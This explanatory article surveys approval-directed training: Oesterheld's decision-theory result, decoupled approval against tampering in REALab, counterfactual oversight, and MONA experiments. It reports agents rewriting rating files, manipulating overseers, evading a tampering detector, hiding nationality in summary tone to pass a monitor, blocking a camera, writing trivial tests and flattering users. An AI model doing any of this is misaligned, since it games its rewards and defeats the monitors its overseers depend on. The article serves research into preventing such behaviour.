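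If Hugh sees only Arthur's choice, he has to estimate how much money it earns. An evidential Hugh gives 990,000 points to taking one box and 11,000 to taking both. A causal Hugh who thought beforehand that the opaque box was equally likely to be full or empty gives 500,000 to one box and 501,000 to both. Arthur's rating now depends only on his choice and not on the contents of the box, so causal and evidential reasoning lead him to the same action.

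The general proof uses the law of total expectation, by which someone's present estimate equals the probability-weighted average of their possible future estimates. So Hugh's extra knowledge cancels out when Arthur averages over everything Hugh might observe. If Hugh sees the result, Arthur is left with his own expected utility, 𝔼[U(H) | a] or 𝔼[U(H) | do(a)]. If Hugh sees only the action, Arthur is left with whichever of these two Hugh used.

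The proof for the second version also requires Hugh's private information to be independent of Arthur's choice. If Hugh had seen the predictor's forecast, he could combine it with the choice to work out the exact payoff. Arthur's own theory would then matter again, even though Hugh had never seen the money.

### Rating before or after the outcome

Christiano claimed that an approval-directed agent avoids getting stuck with a faulty decision theory because the overseer, Hugh, can make judgements about decision theory himself. According to Oesterheld's result, designers can leave the choice of decision theory to Hugh only if he rates each action before making new observations of the world. Christiano seems to have intended something like this, since Oesterheld cites a comment in which Christiano treats it as crucial that the overseer looks only at the action.

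When Hugh rates an action before seeing its results, his ratings are less accurate, and Oesterheld expects that the agent may learn more slowly. Later experiments tested a similar trade-off in training with outcome-dependent approval, where ratings depend on some of what happened after the action. If Hugh bases his ratings on both the action and its results, Oesterheld advises designers to make sure that the agent's and overseer's decision theories agree.

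The result also shows a difference between Christiano's two remedies. Hugh weighs the possibilities by his own decision theory when he rates what was best given Arthur's knowledge, but leaves the weighing to Arthur when he rates outcomes he has seen by their value. This makes no difference in the bridge example, so Hugh can safely follow Christiano's advice to do both. In Newcomb's problem, the two methods would give opposite answers if Hugh used causal decision theory and Arthur used evidential decision theory.

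Few people will ever face a choice like Newcomb's problem, and Oesterheld accepts that the two theories probably agree in most situations. He expects them to disagree more often for AI systems because programs are easy to copy. An agent that deals with a copy of itself can treat its own choice as strong evidence of what the copy will do, even though neither choice causes the other.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) give a more familiar example in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. Suppose a self-driving car tests careful and aggressive driving by choosing between them at random each day, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. Careful driving may well do better in this test. But once such cars are common and people know they always drive carefully, other drivers may cut them off, so careful driving produces worse results than it did in the test.

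### What the model leaves undecided

Oesterheld does not argue for either decision theory. He analyses two extremes, and an overseer who learns partly from the action and partly from the world falls between them. The proof requires both agent and overseer to use some form of expected utility. It does not cover purely logical connections, such as the one between two programs that run the same code, though he thinks the results would probably extend to them.

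The model also assumes that the agent already has a picture of the world and deliberately applies CDT or EDT to it. A network trained on rewards may do neither. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) found that simple learning agents maximized expected utility in Newcomb's problem, and contrasted this with CDT.

Bell, Oesterheld and colleagues reached a different result by giving the predictor the agent's policy, meaning the probability p that the agent will take one box, instead of having it forecast the particular choice. The average reward is 10p for one box and 5 + 10p for both. Taking both boxes is worth 5 more at any given p, so an agent that learns a value for each action and keeps trying both actions can settle only on taking both boxes. It then earns 5 per round, while an agent that always took one box would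 earn 10. If the predictor instead forecasts the action with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary one in which such a learner can find the better choice. An agent that stops exploring early might also settle on one box.

In these experiments and proofs, the reward comes directly from the world, as it does when Hugh sees the money. Rating only the choice would remove the learner's difficulty, because if Hugh gives 990,000 points for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both in every round, the agent only has to learn which number is larger. But Hugh's scores depend on his belief that the predictor is right 99% of the time. If the predictor's accuracy fell to 50%, taking both boxes would be better by either theory, and an overseer who never looked at the money would keep rewarding the wrong choice.

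## Keeping the agent's actions from corrupting its own ratings

Hugh can rate an action more accurately if he waits to see how it turns out. But by then the action may have changed Hugh or the file that stores his ratings. Tampering means changing the process that produces or records ratings, and it lets an agent collect approval for actions that Hugh would have rejected.

### How an action reaches its own rating

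In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. The assistant might get the user hooked on games, because someone with simple, predictable wants is easier to satisfy. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, describes a cruder version in the Alignment Newsletter. The assistant rewrites the file that stores the user's answers so that it shows maximum satisfaction.

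Arthur would leave the file alone if he predicted Hugh's disapproval, but a predictor trained on the file may learn to predict its contents instead of what Hugh thinks. A network trained directly on ratings is more exposed still, because training uses whatever number arrives:

1. The agent acts.
2. The action changes the world, which may include Hugh or the file.
3. Hugh rates the action, and the file passes on a number.
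4. Training makes the action more likely if the number is high.

An action that rewrites the file in step 2 is credited with the altered rating in step 4. Myopic optimization, which credits each action only with its own rating, removes the reward for setting up later tampering, but it doesn't help when a single action does the tampering. If δ(a) is Hugh's true rating of action a, and c(a) is the average amount that carrying out a adds to the rating that arrives, training favours the action with the highest δ(a) + c(a). A large enough c(a) can therefore make training favour a, however low δ(a) is.

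### Drawing two actions instead of one

Hugh could prevent this by rating every action before the agent carries it out, but the agent would then have to wait for him each time. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a method that avoids the wait. At each step,

1. the policy draws an action, and the agent carries it out,
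2. the policy independently draws a second action, called the query,
3. Hugh rates the query as a thing to do in the situation the agent was in, and
4. training makes the query more or less likely, depending on the rating that arrives.

The action from step 1 can still corrupt the rating, but that rating now counts for or against the query.

Suppose an honest action merits 0.7 and a tampering action merits 0.1, but carrying out the tampering makes every reported rating 1. These numbers are only illustrative. If Hugh rates the action the agent has just carried out, tampering gets 1 and the honest action gets 0.7, so training favours tampering. Now suppose the draws are independent and the agent tampers half the time. The average ratings are

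honest: 0.5 · 0.7 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.85,

tampering: 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.55.

Training now favours the honest action. As the agent tampers less, the averages move back towards 0.7 and 0.1.

The honest action leads by 0.3, which is half the true difference, because half the ratings carry no information. If the agent tampered 90% of the time, the lead would be only 0.06. An agent that always tampered would receive only 1s and could not learn anything from them.

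### The theorem and its assumption

Uesato and colleagues proved their results for a milder kind of tampering, which adds the same amount to the rating whatever the query is, such as pressing a button that adds 5 to every score. If the agent presses the button half the time, the average rating is 3.2 for the honest action and 2.6 for pressing the button. The difference of 0.6 is the same as it would be without tampering.

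The proof is short for policy-gradient training, which adjusts the network's parameters after each rating by

α · (rating that arrives) · ∇ log π(k).

Here π(k) is the probability of drawing query k, ∇ log π(k) is the change in the parameters that makes k more likely, and α sets the size of the step. Let C be the average amount that tampering adds. Because the draws are independent, C is the same for every query, so on average tampering contributes

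α · C · (the sum of ∇π(k) over all queries).

The probabilities add up to 1, so changes in them add up to 0 and the term vanishes. The average update is therefore the same as it would be with uncorrupted ratings, although individual updates are noisier.

Hugh doesn't have to recognize tampering for this to work. As Shah puts it, when the agent asks about rewriting the file, Hugh only has to notice that this wouldn't help the agent be a good assistant. But he must judge correctly how each action will work out in the long run, because the theorem assumes his ratings are accurate before anything corrupts them.

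The team proved a similar result for Q-learning, in which the agent estimates each action's rating and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. But independent draws were not enough here. In one test, the honest action deserved a rating of 1 and the tampering action deserved 0, but tampering added 10 to whatever rating the agent received. Whenever the estimates favoured tampering, the agent both carried out that action and asked about it more often. The two draws were therefore correlated over the whole run, even though they were independent at each step, and most of the inflated ratings went to tampering.

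Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by making larger updates for actions that the agent rarely asks about. With the correction, the agent favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs. Without the correction, it did so in 15 runs, and when it received ratings for the actions it had carried out, it did so in none.

### Apples and movable blocks

To test the method on larger networks, the team used REALab, a simulated 3D world where the agent can physically interfere with its own ratings. The distance between two blocks encodes each rating. Pushing one block corrupts the next rating, and pushing the other corrupts all later ones.

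In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Approval came from a network that had learned the task from secure rewards and that neither rewarded nor penalized tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed ratings ever differed by more than 10.

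| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows roughly how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it gains nothing by it, and decoupled policy-gradient training matches that rate. But most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came before decoupling. The ordinary agent used a form of Q-learning, so the fairest comparison is with the two Q-learning rows. One-step training on approval cut tampering from 78% to 26%, and decoupling cut it further to 12%. The agent trained on approval of its own actions collected apples until it came across a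 block, then threw the block and went back to the apples.

In a second task, decoupling made no visible difference. The approving network had learned to penalize tampering, and every agent trained on its approval tampered in 1 to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Decoupling helped much more in 1,000 randomly generated decision problems, where the corruption was larger than the true rewards. Decoupled policy-gradient training earned at least 80% of the approving agent's score in all of them, while training on approval of the action taken reached that level in 35%.

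Uesato and colleagues also tried punishing tampering. They trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by an agent it had not seen before, then used it to penalize a new agent and end the episode whenever it detected tampering. The new agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without the detector ending the episode. The researchers think a detector would work better alongside decoupling, which doesn't reward the tampering that the detector misses.

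### When tampering favours itself

Now suppose tampering raises only its own rating to 1 and sets the honest action's rating to 0. If the agent tampers half the time, the averages become

honest: 0.5 · 0.7 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.35,

tampering: 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.55.

Training favours tampering even though the draws are independent. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. Manipulating Hugh could easily be self-aggrandizing in this sense.

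Whether the method fails depends on how often the agent already tampers. If it tampers with probability q, the honest action averages 0.7 · (1 − q) and tampering averages 0.1 + 0.9 · q, so tampering has the higher average only when q is above 37.5%. If the agent tampers one time in ten, honesty averages 0.63 and tampering 0.19, so training pushes the agent towards honesty. If Hugh instead rated the action the agent had carried out, tampering would get 1 and honesty 0.7, no matter how rare tampering was. Uesato and colleagues suspect that something like this explains their success in REALab, where the blocks don't strictly satisfy the assumption either, but they left a proof to later work.

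This calculation also assumes that the effect wears off before the next rating. REALab resets after each episode, but Shah points out that the real world often doesn't. If one act of manipulation changed Hugh permanently, it would affect all his later ratings, as if q were 1. Decoupling also helps little when an act does its damage the first time, such as rewriting the program that computes the reward. The agent may try this while exploring, and withholding credit for the act afterward is too late. Shah expects that removing the incentive to tamper will help more with a future system that reasons about an action before trying it.

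Decoupling also makes Hugh's job harder. He has to rate actions that were never taken, so he must imagine their results unless someone simulates them. One way to simulate them is to let a frozen copy of the model continue from each action. The approving network in REALab did not have this problem, and it could supply ratings throughout training runs of about 100 million steps, far more than any person could.

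*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes decoupling as a particularly pure version of process-based feedback, in which people evaluate individual actions instead of the overall result. An action can still change what users will want later, but training gives it no credit for the change. According to the paper, relying on detection may not work because it may be impossible to tell whether a system is influencing its users' preferences.

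*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that agents built on language models still exploit flawed rewards in a set of small test worlds, and that reinforcement learning does not correct this. The paper does not test decoupled approval, which addresses a different problem. Decoupling protects Hugh's ratings from the agent's actions, but if Hugh's standard is flawed, his ratings will still be flawed too.

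### Reviewing a few decisions at random

The system Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about is based on Christiano's idea of counterfactual oversight. It acts on predictions of Hugh's answers and rarely consults him. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, the system flips a heavily biased coin each time it needs Hugh's feedback and consults him only if the coin comes up heads, which might happen once in 100,000 decisions. A group of machines making a million decisions a day would need about ten answers from Hugh, so he could spend half an hour on each.

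The agent must not be able to predict which decisions Hugh will review. Otherwise it would be able to behave well in those and do as it liked in the rest. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano has the agent decide first and only then chooses at random whether the decision will get a rating. The rated decisions then can't differ noticeably from the others, so an agent that behaves well on them must also behave well elsewhere. He doubted that anyone would need a cryptographically secure source of random numbers for this, but he wanted to know that an almost perfectly robust version existed.

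This guarantee covers typical behaviour better than rare disasters. If an agent makes one terrible decision in 10,000 and Hugh reviews one decision in 100,000, he will see about one terrible decision for every billion the agent makes, and by then the agent will have made about 100,000 terrible ones.

To keep an action from corrupting its own rating, the review has to come before the action takes effect, and random selection alone doesn't ensure this. Christiano's scheme with two learners meets this condition because the system discards every proposal that the operator scores. *Human in counterfactual loop* allows Hugh to give feedback long after the decision, and by then the action may have taken effect and could influence what he says.

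Hugh reviews very few of the agent's actions, and the rest can also change him. Training doesn't reward an action for changing him, because it scores each decision separately. But Hugh will review later proposals, and if the change makes him favour the kind of action that caused it, the agent may learn to take that kind of action more often, as in the example where tampering reinforces itself.

### What Hugh's attention lets in

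Hugh has to look at a description of an action whether he rates queries or reviews proposals. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano acknowledges that training on Hugh's scores would favour actions that distort his judgement when he merely views them, and that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker. If a proposal merits 0.1 but its wording persuades Hugh to give it 0.9, training uses the 0.9 even if the agent never carries out the proposal. An independent draw doesn't help, because the query itself causes the distortion.

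Some of this influence works by misleading Hugh, and another AI system might be able to rebut a misleading proposal before he scores it. Christiano was also concerned about proposals that threaten Hugh, or that attack his computer and make it record approval before he can consult anyone. An agent's opportunity to do any of this depends on what it can show him. An agent that can only propose moving left or right has almost no opportunity, but an assistant that submits several pages of text has a great deal.

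## Training on one step at a time with far-sighted approval

Decoupled approval keeps an action from earning credit for corrupting its own rating, but an agent can still act now to make a high rating easier to earn later. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a training method that Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, removes the reward for doing this. Non-myopic approval is Hugh's immediate rating of how much an action seems likely to help later. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only from Hugh's judgment of what will help.

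### Reward hacking in one step or several

In single-step reward hacking, an agent gets a high reward for one undesired action, such as a flattering reply. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high total reward. A step ends when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its surroundings that it can take into account.

Suppose Arthur sets up a filter that deletes complaints from restaurants, and a week later he books five tables under false names. The filter alone brings Arthur no reward, and without it the bookings would lead to complaints. With both, Hugh gets a table and thinks all went well. In ordinary reinforcement learning, Hugh's high rating in the second week also makes Arthur more likely to set up such filters, even if Hugh found the filter slightly odd when he saw it.

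Farquhar and colleagues consider hacks like this much harder to detect than single-step ones. There are more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and early steps can disable the checks on later ones. The agent can also reach situations nobody has seen before. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told Filan that in such situations, people may trust the numerical reward more than their own understanding.

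MONA is meant to work even when nobody notices the bad behaviour, whereas the usual remedy, changing the reward, requires someone to notice it first. For example, Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious emails, while its developers scan all outgoing code. If the developers use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. An overseer who rates each step has no reason to prefer compressed code, so MONA would not reinforce the compression, even if the overseer had never thought of it.

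### Two sources of foresight

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the expected sum of the current reward and all later ones, with γ discounting the later ones. MONA replaces this sum with

r(now) + approval(now).

The first term is the immediate reward, such as a point for completing the task, and is often zero in the middle of a task. The second is Hugh's estimate of how much the action has improved the agent's prospects. Developers can use a single score for both.

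Farquhar and colleagues describe these as two sources of foresight. In ordinary training, foresight comes from optimizing the whole sum, while in MONA it comes from the reward itself, because Hugh considers the future when he gives his rating. The agent may find a strategy that Hugh would not have found, as long as he can see why each step is a good idea.

Other researchers had already used short-sighted learning from far-sighted feedback. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone described in 2008, a person scores an agent's actions as it takes them. According to *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), TAMER relies on the trainer to consider each action's long-term implications, and the agent then chooses the action with the best one-step feedback. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the original version sets the discount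 factor γ to 0. This work focused on learning efficiently from people rather than on reward hacking.

Ought, the developer of an AI research assistant, published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* in 2022. The essay proposed breaking long tasks into small ones that people could understand, and judging an AI system by its reasoning instead of its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, for example, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Similarly, a business adviser could learn from the decisions that looked good to a careful supervisor beforehand, instead of those that turned out to be profitable. Safety was a main concern, and Ought argued that a system trained on outcomes will eventually have an incentive to game how people measure them.

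Researchers called this approach process supervision, but the term's meaning changed. Lindner told Filan that some people had used it for exactly what MONA does, but that by 2025 it usually meant rewarding individual steps while still optimizing the sum of the rewards. One of the MONA researchers said that Farquhar and colleagues' paper was partly meant to separate the original idea from other methods called process supervision.

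### An example with two steps

A simple example shows the difference between the two versions. An agent writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program. Hugh rates the tests, and the agent earns a reward for the program based on how many of those tests it passes. Trivial tests are much easier to pass than honest ones, and Hugh likes them only slightly less. The numbers are illustrative, and γ is 1.

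| | Rating of the tests | Later reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial tests | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.85 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests, because they earn a total of 1.85 and the honest tests earn 1.5. Hugh rates the honest tests 0.05 higher, but that is too little to outweigh the extra 0.4 that the trivial tests earn later. With MONA, the agent learns to write tests from Hugh's ratings alone, which are 0.9 for the honest tests and 0.85 for the trivial ones, so training favours the honest tests. The later reward of 0.6 or 1.0 affects only how the agent learns to write programs.

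Hugh therefore doesn't have to know that trivial tests are part of a hack, or how much reward the hack will earn. In ordinary training he would have to mark the trivial tests down by more than 0.4, but with MONA any consistent preference for honest tests is enough. If he were impressed by the neatness of the trivial tests and gave them 0.95, though, MONA, like ordinary training, would train the agent to write them.

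If Hugh gives both kinds of test the same rating, MONA doesn't push the agent toward either, and the agent's choice depends on its prior habits. Filan found this worrying, since trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write. If preparing a hack earned as much approval as normal work, he said, he would have to care a great deal about what the model was likely to try first. Lindner replied that he didn't expect ties, because the first steps of a hack usually look strange for the task, and even a rater who can't say what is wrong will tend to score them a little lower.

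### Following the arrows

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about what the agent has an incentive to control. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which each action, state and reward is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the first directly affects the second. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could get a higher reward by setting that thing directly.

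These incentives can be found by following the diagram's arrows from the agent's action. The agent can have an incentive to control any point on a path from that action to a reward that counts towards its objective. Everitt and colleagues set out this criterion in *Agent Incentives* (2021). The proofs in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) show that the absence of such a path rules out an incentive in every model that fits the diagram, while the presence of one guarantees only that the incentive exists in at least one such model.

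Theorem 3.1 in Farquhar and colleagues' paper states that an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, when acting at step i, has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i to the end of the episode. An agent trained with MONA has a control incentive over the state its action produces, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later state or reward.

In the example with the tests, one route is

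writing the tests → the finished tests → the program's results → the later reward.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the objective for writing the tests includes the later reward. Writing the tests affects that reward through the finished tests and the program's results, so the agent can gain by controlling either. Longer episodes have similar causal routes to every later reward, which proves the first half of the theorem.

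With MONA, the tests still affect the later reward, but that reward doesn't count when training scores the writing of the tests. The only routes that end at something that counts are

writing the tests → the finished tests → the immediate reward, and

writing the tests → the finished tests → Hugh's approval.

No route to either passes through a later state or reward, so the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. This proves the second half.

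MONA does not close the last route. The agent can still gain by influencing Hugh's current rating, for example by adding a comment that describes ten trivial tests as a thorough set of unusual cases. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval, including by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well.

The proof also depends on what Hugh sees before he rates the tests. If he first waits for the program's results, the diagram needs an arrow from those results to his approval. The tests can then affect his approval through a later state, and the incentive returns, as it did in an experiment where a frozen model carried out the second step to produce the approval. The theorem is about what training rewards, and a network trained this way might still learn a motive to plan ahead.

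### Tests and programs

Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this example, called Test-driven Development. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. It first wrote ten tests for a short programming problem, then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model rated the tests. Each test got 1 point if its input was allowed and its expected answer was correct, 0.3 if only one was true, and 0 otherwise. The rating was the average over the tests. The rater's instructions did not include checking whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

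The rating of the tests counted only a tenth as much as the reward for the program. With this weighting, the totals in the table would be 0.69 for honest tests and 1.085 for trivial ones. Ordinary training would favour trivial tests even more strongly, while the ranking under MONA would stay the same.

The team trained agents both ways with identical feedback, using ten random seeds for each method. The only difference was whether the reward for the program also counted towards writing the tests. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was repeating one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Later in training, its programs returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests, and its program sorted the list.

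The ordinary agent earned the higher reward in training, but the MONA agent did better when Farquhar and colleagues ran both agents' programs on high-quality tests that had no part in the training reward. So the reward the ordinary agent was maximizing had become a misleading measure of how well it did the task.

Both agents tried trivial tests during training, so the MONA agent had the chance to learn to write them. Lindner thinks the rater probably had some preference for more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that this is probably the main reason the MONA agent did not learn to write trivial ones. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a rater that had no such preference. It does show that the same slightly discerning rater can be good enough for MONA but not for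 ordinary reinforcement learning.

The set-up was also artificial in that the researchers told Gemini that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Gemini had already had so much training in programming that it had little left to learn, and the instruction gave it room to improve. Without this instruction, ordinary reinforcement learning still taught the agent to write trivial tests, while the MONA agent learned nothing new.

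### Loan decisions from a monitored summary

In the second experiment, the same model learned to accept or reject invented loan applications. It first summarized each application, then decided from the summary alone. It was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash read the summary and gave a penalty of up to 1 for mentioning or hinting at nationality. A decision earned 1 if it matched the recorded answer and −1 if it didn't.

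The researchers had arranged for the forbidden information to be useful. The answer was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. Whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses gave the right answer in only 70% of cases. An agent that relied on income and expenses could therefore average at most

0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · (−1) = 0.4,

while one that knew the nationality could score 1.

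Across five random seeds per method, the ordinary agents scored well above 0.4, which should have been impossible without information about the applicant's nationality. The MONA agents scored about 0.4. Both kinds of agent had average monitor penalties below 0.002, so the monitor detected almost nothing in the ordinary agents' summaries.

To test whether nationality influenced the decisions, the researchers changed it from Welsh to English or the reverse and left everything else the same, including the answer on file. The change should lower an agent's score only if the agent uses nationality. The MONA agents' scores barely changed, but the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, so the ordinary agents must have been using it. Their summaries conveyed nationality through tone, presenting similar facts more or less favourably, though Lindner told Filan that the team did not know exactly how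 the encoding worked.

A mistake in one run suggests that the penalty wasn't what taught the agents to hide nationality. The team accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still left nationality out of the text and conveyed it through the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it tried during training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a summary can pass a monitor and still carry forbidden information, but much weaker evidence that training against a monitor teaches evasion, as in the example with the malicious emails.

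Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether the hack took two coordinated steps. They gave the ordinary agent's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and compared its decisions with the agent's. Early in training, both did about equally well, so the agent had found a slant that would sway almost any reader. Later the agent did better than the untrained copy, which suggests that it had learned both to write hints in the summaries and to read them. MONA doesn't reward the summary for either strategy, because the reward comes only with the decision.

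Filan pointed out that any summary might reveal a little about nationality by accident, and that MONA does reward the agent for using such clues when it makes its decision. Lindner guessed that this didn't happen because the training was too weak or the model wasn't good enough at decoding, and thought it might happen with stronger optimization. He added that accidental encoding was more likely here, where the secret was a choice between two nationalities, than when the agent would have to pass on more information.

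MONA also didn't reward the agent for making its summaries useful. They were useful anyway, probably because each application contained only a few facts and the agent could repeat them all. Lindner expects that decisions would be worse if applications were long and summaries had a length limit, unless the rater also considered whether the summary contained everything relevant.

### The camera and the boxes

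Language models were too hard to train over many steps, so Farquhar and colleagues used a much simpler world for their third experiment, Camera Dropbox. An agent can push two boxes around a grid, usually four squares by four. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push both into the hole.

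An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so an agent that gets both boxes in earns at least 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while an agent that stops after one earns less than 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning should therefore learn to block the camera. In MONA, blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, so its value depends on the approval. The researchers trained a policy to push in only one box and based the approval for each move on how well this policy would do afterwards. Because the policy would never push in a second box, blocking the camera did not improve how well it would do.

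The researchers calculated this agent's best actions exactly, using value iteration rather than a neural network, and could choose its optimization horizon, the number of steps over which rewards count. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took few moves and eventually from all of them. In a variant where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it began to cheat only at longer horizons.

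When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the one-step agent solved the task less often. Looking several steps ahead made up for this, and over a range of horizons the agent still did the task without blocking the camera. Lindner said he was surprised how little the errors mattered. But random errors don't push the agent toward any particular plan, and he thought systematic errors could be a bigger problem, for example if an overseer consistently liked moves that happened to prepare a hack.

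The team repeated the comparison with neural networks and PPO, a widely used training algorithm. On average over ten runs of each method, MONA again led to the intended behaviour, while ordinary reinforcement learning led to blocking the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) later reproduced this contrast using the public code.

To test whether MONA worked by keeping the agent from discovering the trick, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with an agent that already blocked the camera every time. In all three runs the agent unlearned the habit, in about as many training steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the task. Removing the reward was therefore enough here to stop an agent that already knew the trick from using it.

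In a fourth experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them the hack of taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried to coordinate, for example by hinting at their limits in messages, but they settled on ordinary bidding, as they did with MONA. The researchers attributed this result to the complicated learning set-up and left the experiment out of their main results.

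In the other three settings, they had worked hard to make reward hacking appear and be easy to see. Their results are good evidence that MONA can prevent a multi-step hack that ordinary reinforcement learning would find, but they don't show how often ordinary reinforcement learning finds such hacks in practice. Lindner hoped that later work would use more realistic tasks.

### What fits into one step

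MONA does nothing to prevent reward hacking within a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. In RLHF, developers typically optimize a chatbot for one reply at a time, which is why Lindner told Filan that RLHF is already, in a sense, a kind of MONA. Switching to MONA would therefore change very little for a chatbot that flatters its users in each reply.

The programming experiment also allowed a single-step hack. The agent could write a program that looked up each test's input and returned the expected answer instead of solving the problem. This works even with tests written in good faith. MONA rewarded the hack as much as ordinary reinforcement learning did, and the researchers discouraged it with the penalty for long programs. A program with 200 extra characters of such special cases would lose 0.4, the value of four of the ten tests.

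The remedy was simple because someone had noticed the problem, and Farquhar and colleagues expect hacks to be easier to notice when they are contained in a single step. They also argue that a single step can usually do less damage, since developers can choose how large a step is, and that a single-step hack is more likely to be useless than dangerous. These are practical arguments, not proofs, and they are less convincing for a very capable agent, which might do a great deal in one step.

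The size of a step therefore matters a great deal. Many tasks have a natural one, such as a turn in a conversation or a single request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately, but to keep it safely smaller than any step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. Lindner suggested letting an AI research assistant work for an hour and then rating its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and rating the result. Larger steps give the agent more room to discover good strategies, but also more room to set up a hack and benefit from it before anyone rates its work. For an agent far more capable than people, the researchers accept that the safe size might be very small and that nobody may know what it is. Christiano faced a similar problem when he proposed keeping each action too small to contain a plan for seizing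 control.

Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for AI systems later than those of early 2025, whose reward hacking people might fail to notice. They did not recommend it for the early 2025 systems. They thought developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking there, and advised them to improve their monitoring first.

### Why a shorter horizon is no guarantee

Farquhar and colleagues found that looking further ahead in training doesn't always lead an agent to earn more reward and find more hacks. In their counterexample, an agent chooses between two paths and then has no further choices. Lindner gave rewards for a similar case.

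| | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

With a horizon of one step, the agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path. With a horizon of two, it compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path. With all three steps, it compares 91 with −91 and takes the upper path. The one-step agent takes the path with the higher total only because the first reward happens to have the same sign as the total.

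An agent could reach a reward hack by accident in the same way. If the 100 on the upper path came from tampering with a sensor, the one-step agent would still take that path and collect the 100, although the 100 played no part in its choice. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead can carry out a much longer hack if the first steps are attractive for some other reason. In MONA, that reason could be Hugh's approval.

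For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that myopic training rules out any particular class of reward hacks. They think finding a hack by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one, and that such accidents are highly unlikely in the real world, where plans that look good but turn out badly are hard to find. Lindner told Filan that the team had looked for assumptions that would support a guarantee and found none they were happy with. One candidate was that an agent acting at random would very rarely stumble into a harmful long-term strategy that looks good at first, but this assumes much of what a guarantee would have to show. Filan suggested assuming instead that the reward at each step depends mainly on the reward at the step before. The outlook two years ahead would then usually predict the tenth year better than the outlook one year ahead, and a case like the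 one in the table would be rare. Lindner preferred this to the team's own ideas, but said somebody would still have to work out the details.

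## Building the approval signal and what it costs in performance

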